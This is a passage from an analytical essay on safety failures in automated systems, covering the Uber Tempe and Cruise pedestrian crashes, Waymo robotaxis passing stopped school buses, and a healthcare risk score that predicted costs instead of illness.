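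Before the crash, Uber wanted its self-driving cars to brake for real dangers but not to brake hard for false alarms. These aims conflicted, and Uber reconciled them by assuming that the operator would be attentive. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But this operator had spent 34% of her driving time on that trip looking down towards the centre console, and the NTSB considered such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation.

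### Pulling over or staying still

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived.

Cruise hired a law firm to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two published reports, which Cruise had partly redacted. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Carrier Management (2024) summarised Exponent's findings as three errors by the car: it did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and located itself incorrectly.

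Those errors affected what the car did next. Cruise told NHTSA that the car's response to a collision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would often pull over out of traffic, but in other cases it would stay where it was. This time it registered an impact from the side and began to pull over about 0.05 seconds after stopping. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which the car treated as a fault in its own motion. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

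A rule to pull over after a crash conflicts with a rule to stay still when someone may be under the car. Cruise had a way to choose between them, so its requirements were not strictly contradictory, and a controller with perfect knowledge of the collision could have met both. However, the choice depended on facts the car could not reliably establish. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was* quotes Exponent's finding that just before impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors used to detect collisions.

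If a glancing blow and a person under the car produce the same readings, the designers have to decide which mistake is worse. Staying put unnecessarily blocks a lane, which is a real problem, since Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that caused congestion and obstructed emergency crews. But moving with a person underneath can drag them along the road, which is worse, so the car should stay still unless it has good evidence that nobody is there.

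Better perception might also have prevented the dragging. One of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, and the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian until 0.3 seconds before impact. Exponent's findings therefore support describing the fault either as a requirement that relied too heavily on the sensors or as a model that made too little use of their data.

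Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Requiring permission would have given them time to look before the car moved.

He also questions whether the first impact was unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided touching the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Four seconds earlier, the car had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. Requirements that covered every collision course between the car and a pedestrian could still be insufficient, because they would not cover a pedestrian whom another road user is about to hit.

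Cruise issued a recall (a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect) for the software in November 2023. NHTSA recorded the defect as a fault in how the car behaved after a collision.

### Stopping for school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in the rest of the United States, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

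Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

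Of the three road cases, this is the clearest failure of consistency. "Don't obstruct a school bus" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both sensible rules, and a car can usually obey both. They conflict when the software predicts that staying stopped would obstruct the bus. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the first rule was already in the software. A team that tested the new prediction method in isolation could have found it more accurate than the old one and still released a more dangerous car.

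Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that stopped its cars from putting the first rule ahead of the second. It reported 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 by the time of the recall, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the updates. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations, which brought the district's count to 23 by late January 2026, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

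At least one later violation happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

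Asking a person is a reasonable safeguard, much like the one Koopman recommends for Cruise, but it makes the correctness of the person's answer a domain assumption. That assumption was false on 12 January, and even a car that obeyed a perfectly ordered set of rules would have passed the bus if it had relied on the same answer.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had fixed the defect. It said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the remedy complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator wants to establish what caused the later incidents.

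It is therefore too early to say whether the requirement, the model or the test was mainly at fault.

| Possible fault | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | By Waymo's account, one rule wrongly took priority over another | NHTSA is examining whether the new priority was an adequate remedy |
| Model | A new prediction method triggered the conflict, but Waymo does not say its predictions were wrong | On 12 January the car asked for help with the signals; the cause of other incidents is open |
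| Test | The release reached the road with the fault, but the recall filing does not describe the tests | Waymo reported successful validation, yet violations continued |
| Remote assistance | Not part of Waymo's explanation | One assistant gave a wrong answer |

There are some hints that perception was involved. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the district reviewed "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in December. Waymo may have done this because its cars had trouble recognising the signals, or as a precaution. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. If any occurred before the August release, the fault described in the recall can't have caused them.

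### Rates and counterfactuals

None of this shows how often Waymo's cars fail to wait for school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says its cars handle thousands of encounters a week across the country and perform better than human drivers, who commit more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. To compare the two, we would need to know how many stopped school buses each group met in Austin. Two dozen violations would be a rate of 1.2% in 2,000 encounters but 0.12% in 20,000.

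The absence of citations since March is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the cars had met 3,000 stopped buses and every violation had led to a citation, we could be 95% confident that the true violation rate was below about 0.1%. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus without a camera may never receive a citation.

The two crashes are even less informative about rates. Investigators study a crash because somebody was hurt, so they don't see the cases where the same design fault did no harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that number doesn't show how often a pedestrian crossed in front of one or how often an operator had to brake.

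Investigators can ask what a different car would have done in a crash, but they cannot rerun the crash with a better safety argument. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a car running its revised software also avoided the crash. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

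These simulations tested changes to the car rather than to the safety argument. The NTSB found that Uber's test division had no corporate safety plan. If its engineers had had to write down where they expected pedestrians to cross, the people who trained the operators could plausibly have told them that the assumption was false. But this is easy to say with hindsight, and the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft did not reveal its design flaws.

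### A score that predicted costs

Researchers can measure how common a failure is if they have records of everyone a system assessed, including the people it served well. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses such records to examine a commercial tool. American health systems used the tool to choose patients for programmes offering extra care to people with complex needs. At the hospital studied, it had scored 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. Those with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for consideration.

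The developers had trained the tool to predict how much a patient's care would cost. It did this well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the programme was meant to help people who were ill, and cost was a poor measure of illness. Care for Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, a difference the researchers attributed largely to unequal access to care.

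As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model met an incorrect requirement. The health systems wanted to find sick people, but the model was specified to find people who were expensive to treat, which is a simple case of the semantic gap. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which was not part of the specification. They also avoided the main difficulty with the crash investigations, because they could count the patients affected and estimate what would have happened to the same people under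 a different rule.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Most of the improvement came from changing what the model predicted, without changing the type of model.

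The new target is also a substitute. A count of chronic conditions gives well-controlled asthma the same weight as heart failure, and it omits undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people with poor access to care. The 84% figure describes scores, and the study did not follow patients after the change, so it can't show whether more of those who needed help received it.
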